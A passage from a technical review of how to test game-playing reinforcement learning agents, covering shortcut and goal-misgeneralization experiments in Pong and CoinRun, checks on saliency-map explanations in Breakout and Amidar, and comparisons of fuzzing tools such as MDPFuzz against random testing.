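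To check whether ordinary image-based agents used the same shortcut, the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible but let it keep playing. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. In the normal game, the PPO-trained image-based agents averaged 16.4 and the SCoBots 17.2, compared with 14.6 for a human and −20.7 for random play. With the paddle invisible, both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. The scores of DQN agents dropped similarly.

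Delfosse and colleagues showed that the altered game was still playable by training new SCoBots without the opponent in their list of objects. These agents could play both versions, with an average score of 17.5 in the normal one. They won points with steep shots that were hard for the opponent to reach. An agent can therefore play well without information about the opponent, at least if it receives the ball's position directly.

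Removing an object also produces an unfamiliar picture, and the image-based agents might have failed for that reason alone. The LazyEnemy edit, which freezes the opponent while the ball travels towards the agent, avoids this problem because everything stays visible. Blüml and colleagues repeated that test in 2025 on six kinds of agent, each trained on normal Pong. C51, i-DQN and M-DQN are variants of DQN, and IMPALA is an algorithm designed for training on many machines at once. The scores are averages of the middle half of the results:

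| Agent | Normal Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily against the frozen opponent. The edit hadn't made the game harder for people, who did better against the frozen opponent after practising the normal game.

IMPALA's small drop could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap. Blüml and colleagues think its training method may explain its robustness. Its non-standard network could also explain it, but they describe their PPO agent's network inconsistently, once as the standard one and once as similar to IMPALA's. If the second description is right, the network alone can't explain the difference between the two agents. IMPALA was also much weaker at normal Pong than most of the other agents, so it may never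 have learned to exploit the shortcut fully.

A low LazyEnemy score doesn't show where the agent moved its paddle. A tester could get more direct evidence by sending the ball to the same place repeatedly, holding the opponent's paddle at a different height each time, and recording where the agent goes. An agent that uses the shortcut should move with the opponent's paddle even though the ball's path stays the same. Changing only the ball's path would not separate the two cues. The HackAtari tool described by Delfosse and colleagues can make the ball drift up or down, but the opponent would presumably follow it.

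### The coin in CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing how well agents cope with new levels. A program generates each level. The agent starts at the far left, and a coin is at the far right, behind stationary and moving obstacles. The agent gets a reward only for collecting the coin, and hitting an obstacle ends the level.

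Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents had learned to go to a coin or to the right-hand end of a level. They trained PPO agents with the coin at the end, where the two goals lead to the same behavior, then tested them with the coin in random, accessible places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The failure was consistent across training seeds, and Shah and colleagues reproduced it in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022).

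Counting collected coins is a poor way to measure this failure, because an agent running to the right will hit many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels of *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in almost as many, 55.50%.

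With that many levels, a difference of 3.63 percentage points is very unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that the agent was looking for coins. A trained agent avoids monsters and lava better, so it survives to run into more coins. The recordings support this explanation. In one, the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lies behind the agent. Armstrong and colleagues report 71.70% for an agent trained with their proprietary method, which did turn back for the coin. That agent had practised on the altered levels and received one piece of human guidance, so its result shows what a coin-seeking agent can achieve but doesn't indicate how well a standard agent should do without practice.

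Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even the agents that had only ever found the coin at the end of the level missed it slightly less often than they would have missed an invisible one. The visible coin may have had a small influence on them, although they usually ran past it.

They also tested what the agent was pursuing instead. It could have learned to move right or to approach the wall at the end, since both had always led to the coin. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, which supports the explanation that it had learned to move right.

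PPO also trains a *critic*, a part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them across 950 images. The critic and the policy had therefore learned to respond to different things in place of the coin, although they were trained together on the same rewards.

The agent did nothing wrong, in the sense that its training gave it no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level. Its failure is still evidence against the claim that it had learned to collect coins. Changing the training levels helps because it can give the agent a reason to prefer the coin. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by putting the coin in a random place in only 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues spread coins over the rightmost 20% of the level during training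 and obtained agents that coped with coins anywhere in the level.

### Newer tests of learned goals

Random variation in training doesn't always prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines domain randomisation, in which an agent trains on randomly varied levels and tries to maximise its average reward. In computer-generated grid worlds, agents trained this way still pursued the wrong goal. If levels where the intended and wrong goals require different behaviour are rare, an agent can fail all of them and still have a high average reward.

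The paper compares this with training based on *regret*, the difference between the best possible result on a level and the agent's own:

$$\text{regret}(\pi, \ell) = \max_{\pi'} V_\ell(\pi') - V_\ell(\pi),$$

where $V_\ell(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ on level $\ell$. Minimax training tries to reduce the largest regret, so a rare level on which the agent misses the coin can't disappear into an average. In the experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy that the theory calls for.

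Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, extended the object test from one coin to 24 objects, each with a different combination of colour and shape. They trained 108 agents in small mazes, some to reach one target object and others to reach two different targets in successive training stages. They then tested every agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

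The choices were far from random. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, with

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}.$$

Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agents chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects they had never encountered during training.

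Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in another maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Both experiments used image-based agents trained with PPO, but the more influential feature differed, so a tester has to vary both shape and colour.

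Preferences from the first training stage also persisted after the second, even for features that the second target didn't have. An agent's most recent task therefore doesn't reliably predict which objects it will pursue. The mazes were simple, though, and the results don't show how strong these effects would be in a larger game.

### Four kinds of failure

The agents in these experiments failed in different ways. To tell these failures apart, the tester needs to know what the agent did after the edit as well as whether its score dropped.

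| Failure | What the agent has learned | Behaviour after a suitable edit |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised route | A sequence of moves that works from familiar starts | The moves no longer fit, and play breaks down |
| Shortcut | The right task, using a cue that only accompanies the relevant object | It follows the cue when cue and object separate |
| Ignored object | A way of playing that makes no use of the object | Its play stays the same when the object moves or disappears |
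| Wrong goal | To pursue something that coincided with the reward in training | It plays skilfully but goes to the wrong place |

The categories can overlap. The CoinRun agent largely ignored the coin and also pursued a wrong goal, and only the wrong goal explains why it ran through the wall. Ignoring an object isn't always a defect, since a Space Invaders agent that wins without shelter doesn't need the shields. It is a defect in CoinRun because getting the coin is the purpose of the game.

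A wrong goal requires evidence that the agent kept its skills. Armstrong and colleagues state the condition formally. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the training levels, $\mathcal{E}'$ the altered ones, $R$ the intended reward and $R'$ some other reward, with $\pi^R$ and $\pi^{R'}$ for the policies that maximise them. An agent with policy $\pi$ has learned the wrong goal if, for some $R'$,

$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}}, \qquad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}.$$

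In CoinRun, $R'$ rewards moving right. An agent that had memorised a route would fail the second condition, because it would get stuck or die on an unfamiliar level instead of reaching the end.

Langosco and colleagues turned this distinction into a calculation for a small grid maze. They compared the probability of an agent's path if the agent were heading for some goal with the path's probability if the agent were following a fixed rule without a goal. The calculated probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was 0.9999 for one that walked to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single path and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so testers of real games have to rely on edits like the permeable wall.

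Some behaviour that looks like a wrong goal comes from the reward itself. In Kangaroo, the mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues explain that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points in total. An agent that stays there is maximising what its designers rewarded. When the researchers added a reward for progress towards the joey, their agents completed the level. In CoinRun, by contrast, the designers rewarded the intended goal, but the agent still learned to pursue something else.

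Pong is harder to classify. Delfosse and colleagues describe it both as a shortcut and as a case of misaligned goals. The agent is using a shortcut if it is trying to return the ball but misjudges where it is, and pursuing a wrong goal if it has learned to keep its paddle in some fixed relation to the opponent's. Both agents would miss the ball in LazyEnemy and might move their paddles in the same way, so the distinction may make no practical difference there. In either case, the remedy is to train the agent in games where the opponent's paddle doesn't reveal where the ball is.

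## Testing explanations drawn from saliency maps

Testers check whether an agent uses the opponent's paddle only if somebody suspects that it does. For agents that play from images, such suspicions often come from a *saliency map*, an overlay on the game screen that highlights the pixels to which the agent's network is most sensitive. Many researchers have gone further and used these maps to explain what an agent has learned. Atrey and colleagues, whose work appeared online in 2019 and at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2020, tested three such explanations by editing the game state in Toybox.

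### Three ways to make a saliency map

*Jacobian saliency* measures how much an output of the network changes when one pixel changes very slightly. If $f(x)$ is the network's score for an action and $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, the saliency of that pixel is

$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

The Jacobian is the table of these derivatives for all pixels and outputs. Atrey and colleagues trace its use on game-playing agents to *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). The derivatives are quick to calculate, but in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues found the resulting maps hard to interpret. They point out that changing an image in the direction of the derivatives tends to produce an image unlike any real game screen.

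They proposed *perturbation saliency*, which blurs a small patch of the latest frame and measures how much the agent's preferences change. Let $I_t$ be the frame at time $t$, $A(I_t)$ a blurred copy of it, and $M_{ij}$ a mask that is strongest at position $(i,j)$ and fades with distance. With $\odot$ for multiplication pixel by pixel, the altered frame and its saliency are

$$I'_t = I_t \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A(I_t) \odot M_{ij}, \qquad S(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2.$$

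$\pi_u$ is the network's raw scores for the actions, before it converts them to probabilities. The sequence $I'_{1:t}$ contains all the frames so far, with only the last one blurred. If the patch contains Pong's ball, the blur makes the ball's position uncertain, and a high value means this uncertainty affects the agent's choice. Greydanus and colleagues repeated the calculation every five pixels, which takes 256 blurred versions of an 80 by 80 frame. A second map shows the effect on the critic's estimate of future reward.

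*Object saliency*, which Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, works with whole objects. A program finds the objects by sliding small reference pictures across the screen, then paints over one object at a time in the background colour. If $s_o$ is the image $s$ without object $o$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the network's estimate of future reward after action $a$, the object's saliency is

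$$w_o = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a).$$

A positive value means that the object raises the estimate. These maps are easier to read than patches of highlighted pixels, but still not easy. Iyer and colleagues asked 40 people whether a set of object maps belonged to a short Ms. Pac-Man video, and the participants answered correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### From a map to a claim about the agent

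Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that won more than 95% of its games, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. While the agent prepared this shot, the saliency map highlighted little besides the agent's paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploited the deterministic game. But the agent had a recurrent memory, so blurring the ball in one frame didn't erase what the network had stored about the ball's path. A weak response to the blur therefore doesn't show that the agent was playing without using information about the ball.

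Atrey and colleagues surveyed 90 papers to see how often researchers drew conclusions like this one. In 11 of the papers, they found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. In all 46, the researchers treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 of the claims came with further experimental evidence, and none of the 21 based on Jacobian maps did.

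Two of the three supported claims come from Annasamy and Sycara (2019). They suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet next to a route it had followed in training. The agent did not eat the pellet and made its usual moves. The third comes from Rupprecht and colleagues (2018), who suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for oxygen. They watched it play and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

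In the full list of claims, 17 come from one paper by Yang and colleagues and 8 from Greydanus and colleagues, so the percentages partly reflect the habits of two teams. Counting by paper gives a similar result, since only 2 of the 11 papers tested any of their claims.

Some of the claims are hard to test at all. One states that a Seaquest agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could ever refute this. They recommend a fixed pattern for such claims:

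$$\{\text{concepts } X\} \text{ are salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\} \text{, resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}.$$

A representation is information that the network extracts from the pixels. For the diver, the pattern might give the claim that *divers* are salient, so the agent has learned *to represent divers and enemies in the same way*, resulting in *the same response to both*. A tester could replace the diver with an enemy in the same place and compare the agent's actions. Different actions would count against the claim more strongly than identical actions would support it, because the agent might shoot at anything that moves.

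The tester can measure $X$ from the map and $B$ from the agent's play, but $R$ is inside the network. Atrey and colleagues tried to assess $R$ by changing the game state and checking whether the saliency of the relevant objects responded as the claim predicts. They produced all three kinds of map for agents trained with A2C for 40 million steps, a choice of model they called arbitrary.

### Shifted and mirrored bricks in Breakout

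For Breakout, they restated the popular tunnelling explanation to fit the pattern: the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and it therefore sends the ball towards it. Greydanus and colleagues had described a "tunneling mode" in which the critic's map suddenly highlighted one part of the wall and kept highlighting it until the tunnel was finished.

Atrey and colleagues started with a frame in which a tunnel was highly salient and edited it in four ways. They mirrored the bricks from left to right, mirrored the bricks together with the ball and paddle, shifted the bricks sideways, and shifted the bricks with the ball and paddle moved to the far left. They expected the tunnel to stay about as salient wherever it was if the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general.

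The tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right, and neither mirrored scene reproduced the original pattern. The researchers concluded that saliency depended heavily on location. A forming tunnel may seem to attract the network's attention only because it is in a part of the screen to which the network is already sensitive.

The experiment measured only saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. The Toybox tests with nearly finished tunnels measured the agents' success directly and supported the same conclusion, but those agents were trained with PPO.

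### The displayed score in Amidar

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The agent might have learned that a rising score goes with reward. Or, since the game is deterministic, it might have been using the score to look up its next move. Atrey and colleagues tested the claim that the agent used the score as a guide for following similar routes in each game. They edited the score in four ways:

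- *Intermittent reset*: the score returned to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- *Random*: it changed to a number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- *Fixed*: it stayed at one number between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- *Decreasing*: it started at 3,000 and fell by 1 to 20 at every step.

They averaged 50 samples over the first 1,000 steps of play. All four edits reduced the agent's reward to some extent, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as in the original game. The researchers then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency over time:

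| Edit | Object map | Perturbation map | Jacobian map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | 0.274 | −0.10 | not reported |
| Random | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Decreasing | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The main text mistakenly describes the correlations for object maps as statistically insignificant for all edits but one, whereas the appendix shows that only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant. The significance values also appear to treat 1,000 consecutive steps as independent observations, which they are not. The correlations are weak either way, with the largest accounting for only about 8% of the variation. Part of even this weak relationship may arise because the researchers froze the reward and set the saliency to zero for the remaining steps after a death.

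Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are not enough to determine how the agent behaves, because very different games came with similar maps. The maps correctly marked the score as important to the network, and changing the score did change how the agent played. But it was not possible to tell from the maps what the agent used the score for, or how badly it would play without the usual numbers.

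### Enemy distance in Amidar

The third claim came from watching the maps, in which enemies seemed more salient when they were close to the player. This would fit an agent that has learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and correlated each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer or farther away and measured the saliency again. A negative correlation means that closer enemies are more salient:

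| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Perturbation map, ordinary play | Perturbation map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.030 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The paper lists a correlation of −0.298 for enemy 2 in the first column, with a p-value of 0.35. With 1,000 frames, that p-value corresponds to a correlation of about −0.030, so the printed figure is probably a misprint.

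The researchers report no correlation between an enemy's distance and its salience, even in ordinary play. Their perturbation maps contradict this. All five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were close, so the impression from watching the maps was partly correct. Most of this relationship disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, which suggests that distance didn't cause it. One possible explanation is that enemies come close mainly in parts of the maze where the network is sensitive anyway.

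Enemy 1 is a possible exception, with a significance value of 0.01, but one result like this among ten tests is weak evidence. The samples were also much smaller after the edits. For the object maps, the published figures imply about 110 to 150 measurements for each of the other four enemies, too few to detect a correlation of 0.1 reliably. For Jacobian maps, the paper lists the slope, correlation and significance value as exactly zero for every moved enemy. A significance value of zero would mean overwhelming evidence of an effect, so this part of the analysis probably failed.

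The test also didn't measure whether the agent avoided the enemies, which was the behaviour in the claim. The tests with chasing enemies had examined this directly.

### Whether saliency should stay the same

Atrey and colleagues argue that the agent's representation is fixed after training, so its relationship to saliency should survive a change to the game. But a fixed network can produce different saliency for the same object in different scenes. Suppose a network's score for an action is $f(x) = x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ indicates a tunnel and $x_2$ indicates that the ball is within reach. Then

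$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = x_2,$$

so the tunnel is salient when the ball is within reach and has no saliency when it isn't. The network has learned the same thing in both cases. Only in a linear network would the derivatives be the same for every image.

The mirrored Breakout scene is a stronger test than the shifted bricks. If an agent treated left and right exactly alike, mirroring the whole screen would swap its scores for moving left and right. Swapping two scores doesn't change the size of the difference in the perturbation formula, so the saliency map would be mirrored too. The mismatch shows that this agent was not perfectly symmetric in that scene. It might still have aimed at both tunnels, with a stronger preference for one. To find out, a tester would have to let it play from both scenes and count how often the ball entered the tunnel.

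The three experiments show that a plausible reading of a saliency map can be wrong, but not how often, because the researchers picked three hypotheses that seemed atypical, interesting or popular. The dependence on the tunnel's location and on the displayed score was found in particular A2C agents, and the paper reports no training replicates. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, overstate the evidence when they cite the work as showing that such explanations frequently fail. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses and experiments to test them, and this advice doesn't depend on the failure rate.

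### Checking the maps themselves

An explanation can also fail because the map misrepresents the network. Greydanus and colleagues tested this by giving agents a cue whose importance they knew. They added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen to show which action an expert agent would probably choose, and trained new agents to copy the expert. Control agents received random hints. The two kinds of agent could not be told apart by their play, but their saliency maps clearly differed in all three games tested. Perturbation maps can therefore reveal that an agent depends strongly on a fixed part of the screen, though this is easier than showing that an agent has a concept of tunnels.

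*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes a different test for neural networks in general. A network's weights contain what it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change its saliency maps. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applied this test to five methods, using DQN agents in four games and 1,000 states per game. The networks were randomised one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. Maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method depended weakly on the output layer compared with maps from a similar method that covers patches instead of blurring them.

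One possible reason is that the perturbation formula adds up the changes in all the action scores. The sum may mainly measure how much the earlier layers respond to the blur, regardless of how the output layer turns that response into action scores. Two agents could therefore have similar maps and choose different actions.

Huber and colleagues also criticise Atrey and colleagues for relying on manual inspection to form and check their hypotheses. This is fair for the choice of hypotheses, but less so for the checks, which measured saliency automatically inside boxes around the objects. The two approaches also test different things, because a map can accurately show which pixels affect a network even when the explanation built on it is wrong.

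Work by Maier and colleagues may offer a new way to test saliency methods. They rewrote the Atari console's emulator so that it provides approximate derivatives, and its memory and screen exactly matched those of a reference emulator in 64 games. Because the console's workings are fully known, researchers can check whether a saliency method identifies the memory and program bytes that produced a pixel. So far the team has demonstrated this on the path from the joystick to the screen and has not tested any trained agents.

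### Checking written explanations by editing the state

Experimental checks are still not routine. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual practice as making maps for a single agent in a few situations and interpreting them by eye.

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) automated the checks on explanations written by a language model. They used the game Crafter, in which a player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. They trained three agents with different rewards: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. The language model drafts an explanation of an agent's choice from evidence that includes importance scores for each input feature. It then splits the draft into claims and tests the doubtful ones with up to three queries each. If the draft attributes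 an action to nearby iron, for example, the system can remove the iron from the game state and run the agent again. The system drops or rewrites claims that fail before it produces the final explanation.

To test the explanations, the researchers had the same language model derive five predictions from each one. Each prediction paired an edit to the state with the action the agent should then take, and was checked against the agent's actual action. Across 41 scenarios, 46% of the predictions were correct, compared with 20% for the best competing method. When the language model reconsidered its draft without running the agent, 18% were correct, about the same as when it skipped verification.

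These figures don't give the share of true statements in an explanation, because each explanation is tested with its own predictions, and vague or simple ones may be easier to confirm. Kim and colleagues also haven't tested whether the explanations help people predict what an agent will do. Their tests check only the agent's next action, so they can't settle a claim about a strategy that takes many steps, such as tunnelling. The tests can also reject a true claim. If either of two monsters is enough to make an agent retreat, removing one leaves the agent's action unchanged, and the system would count that as evidence that the removed monster didn't matter.

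## Searching automatically for states where an agent fails

Foley and colleagues could test every Breakout board with one remaining brick because there are only 108 of them. If any combination of bricks may be missing, there are $2^{108}$ boards, or about $3 \times 10^{32}$, even before varying where the ball starts. That is too many to run, and a tester who picks a few by hand will mostly check for failures that somebody already suspects. In *search-based testing*, a program chooses the starting states and uses the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next. *Fuzzing* is a simple version in which the program makes small random changes to inputs it has already tried.

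Most of this research uses control and driving tasks, where a fall or a collision is a clear failure. Some of it uses small games, but none of the studies described here searches for failures in an Atari game.

### A fuzzing loop

In BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot has to cross rough ground. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, count it as a game and use it to demonstrate their fuzzer. The starting state is the terrain, which they represent as a sequence of ground types such as flat, stairs and stump. The fuzzer spends two hours running the agent on random terrains and storing them. For the next 12 hours it repeats these steps:

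1. It picks a stored terrain.
2. It mutates the terrain by adding small random whole numbers to the codes for the ground types.
3. It makes sure that a good agent could still cross. The first 20 frames stay flat, and a flat stretch separates any two obstacles.
4. It resets the simulator to the new terrain and lets the agent walk for up to 300 frames.
5. If the robot's head touches the ground, it saves the terrain as a failure.
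6. Otherwise, it decides whether the terrain is promising enough to store for further mutation.

MDPFuzz never edits a state mid-run, because Pang and colleagues want each sequence of frames to be one that the simulator could produce. They also ignore single odd actions, since agents often recover from them. In the driving simulator CARLA, they forced a car to steer fully left or right in randomly chosen frames. The car never crashed in 1,000 runs when they did this in 1% of the frames, and it crashed in only 11.5% of runs when they did it in half of them.

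### MDPFuzz's selection rule

The first and last steps of the loop determine where the search goes. To choose a stored state, MDPFuzz uses its *sensitivity*, which measures how much the agent's total reward changes after a small random change to the start. If $r(s)$ is the total reward from state $s$ and $\Delta$ is the change, the sensitivity and the probability of choosing stored state $s_k$ are

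$$E(s) = \frac{|r(s) - r(s+\Delta)|}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}, \qquad P(\text{choose } s_k) = \frac{E(s_k)}{\sum_i E(s_i)}.$$

If three stored states have sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1, the fuzzer picks them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. It picks more sensitive states more often because small changes should be more likely to cause a failure where the agent's results are already unstable.

After mutating $s$ into $s'$ and running the agent without a failure, the fuzzer stores $s'$ if

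$$r(s') < r(s) \quad \text{or} \quad p(s') < \tau.$$

The first condition keeps states in which the agent did worse than before, on the assumption that a falling reward leads towards failure. The second keeps states that led to an unfamiliar run. Here $p(s')$ estimates how densely earlier runs cover the sequence of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_M$ that the agent went through, and $\tau$ is a threshold, normally 0.01. Comparing each new run with every stored one would take too long, so MDPFuzz fits two statistical models, one to single states and one to pairs of consecutive states, and calculates

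$$p = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{M-1}\frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}.$$

This formula relies on the Markov property.

In 12 hours, MDPFuzz found an average of 81 to 162 failures for each of five agents. Pang and colleagues reported that it found far fewer without the familiarity measure, but they did not compare it with random testing. In BipedalWalker, 124 of about 6,600 mutated terrains (1.9%) made the robot fall. In a later study of the same task, an agent trained with the same algorithm failed on random terrains almost as often, so the search may have helped little in this task.

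Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious errors in the original MDPFuzz code. In Coop Navi, a game in which several agents must reach landmarks without colliding, the program stored a reference to the running game instead of a copy of its starting state. The game had finished by the time the fuzzer mutated the stored state, so the fuzzer was changing the final state instead of the starting one. With the errors corrected, a simpler version without the familiarity measure found more failures in three of the four tasks.

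They then rewrote both versions and ran them on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests per method. The simpler version always found at least as many failures as the other, including 33% more in CARLA and 175% more in an aircraft collision-avoidance task. Calculating familiarity also more than doubled the running time in every task except CARLA. Most familiarity values were close to zero or infinity, which may be why the measure gave so little guidance.

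Both versions beat random testing in six of the seven tasks. The exception was Lunar Lander, where the tester again varied only the two components of the starting force. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried four million evenly spaced combinations and found that about 0.5% led to failure. Random testing did as well as the fuzzers even though these failures were concentrated in certain regions, which should have favoured the fuzzers. When a starting state has only two numbers, a grid like this is more useful than a search because it shows where all the failures are.

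### Predicting failures and seeking variety

MDPFuzz assumes that dangerous behaviour earns a low reward. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues point out in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) that this can be wrong, because a driving agent that ignores stop signs may arrive sooner and earn more. They distinguish *functional faults*, in which the agent enters an unsafe state, from *reward faults*, in which it earns too little, and search only for functional faults.

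The testing tool STARLA trains a classifier on episodes to predict which ones contain a functional fault. A genetic algorithm then uses these predictions to search for faulty episodes, repeatedly varying a population of candidates and favouring the most promising. A candidate is valid only if the game could produce its sequence of states and the agent chooses the same actions when it plays from the same start.

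The classifier would learn slowly if it treated every state as unique, so STARLA groups states to which the agent assigns similar values. It divides the agent's value for each action by a chosen number $d$ and rounds the result up to a whole number. Two states are in the same group if these whole numbers match for every action. With $d = 10$, a state with values 12 and 41 for two actions is grouped with one with values 18 and 47. Grouping by the agent's own estimates could hide a fault. If the agent wrongly gives a dangerous state the same values as a safe one, the classifier has to use the rest of the episode to tell them apart.

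STARLA found significantly more faults than random testing did in the same number of episodes. The tested agents were DQNs trained on Cart Pole and Mountain Car, two small control problems.

Other tools try to avoid finding the same failure repeatedly. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared four of them with MDPFuzz and random testing:

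- *QDFuzz* looks for failures in many different categories of behaviour, which the tester defines in advance.
- *CureFuzz* trains one neural network to predict the output of another, and treats a large prediction error as a sign that a situation is new.
- *SeqDivFuzz* stops a run early if it resembles previous runs, to save time for different ones.
- *G-Model* uses a generative model to produce new starting states, and rewards it for runs that end in unfamiliar ways.

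### Five fuzzers against random testing

Kang and colleagues used two control tasks, MountainCar and BipedalWalker, and one driving task, CARLA, but no arcade games. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The researchers deliberately chose agents that rarely failed. From 1,000 random starts, the MountainCar agent failed 1.1% of the time, the BipedalWalker agent 1.6% and the CARLA agent 7.2%.

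Each method had 12 hours per task, and the researchers repeated every search five times. They used an updated MDPFuzz, apparently the simpler version without the familiarity measure. The table gives the average number of failures found and, in brackets, the share of tests that produced one:

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.9%) | 8,026 (1.8%) | 157 (6.6%) |
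| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.3%) | 11,945 (3.3%) | 291 (15.2%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.2%) | 7,330 (5.6%) | 195 (9.0%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.5%) | 1,050 (1.0%) | 188 (7.9%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.2%) | 1,000 (1.1%) | 140 (6.3%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.2%) | 97 (1.3%) | 77 (3.8%) |

MDPFuzz found the most failures in every task, but random testing came second in MountainCar and BipedalWalker because it spends no time choosing states and so can run more tests. In BipedalWalker, QDFuzz found one failure per 18 tests and MDPFuzz one per 30, but MDPFuzz found more overall because it ran almost three times as many tests. In CARLA, the simulator takes most of the time and every method ran only about 2,000 tests, so choosing good states matters more. MDPFuzz's lead in CARLA is uncertain because the number of failures it found varied by about 160 from one search to another, and the paper's significance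 tests appear to combine all three tasks.

In every search in BipedalWalker, CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 failures, the same as the number of starting states it received, so it probably discards each starting state after finding one failure from it. Both CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz ran out of states to mutate in MountainCar and BipedalWalker before the 12 hours ended.

Kang and colleagues also measured the effort of finding failures by the number of mutations behind each one. In MountainCar this was about one for MDPFuzz, QDFuzz and SeqDivFuzz, and nearly 1,000 for G-Model. Since only 1.3% of MDPFuzz's tests failed, the figure presumably includes the successive changes that led to a failing state but not the tests that found no failure. The share of tests that fail is a better guide to the total effort.

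The counts say little about how many different problems the agents had, because two failures counted separately if either the start or the course of the run differed at all. Kang and colleagues therefore sorted the failures into groups of similar starts and groups of similar runs:

| Method | BipedalWalker, starts | BipedalWalker, runs | CARLA, starts | CARLA, runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
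| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
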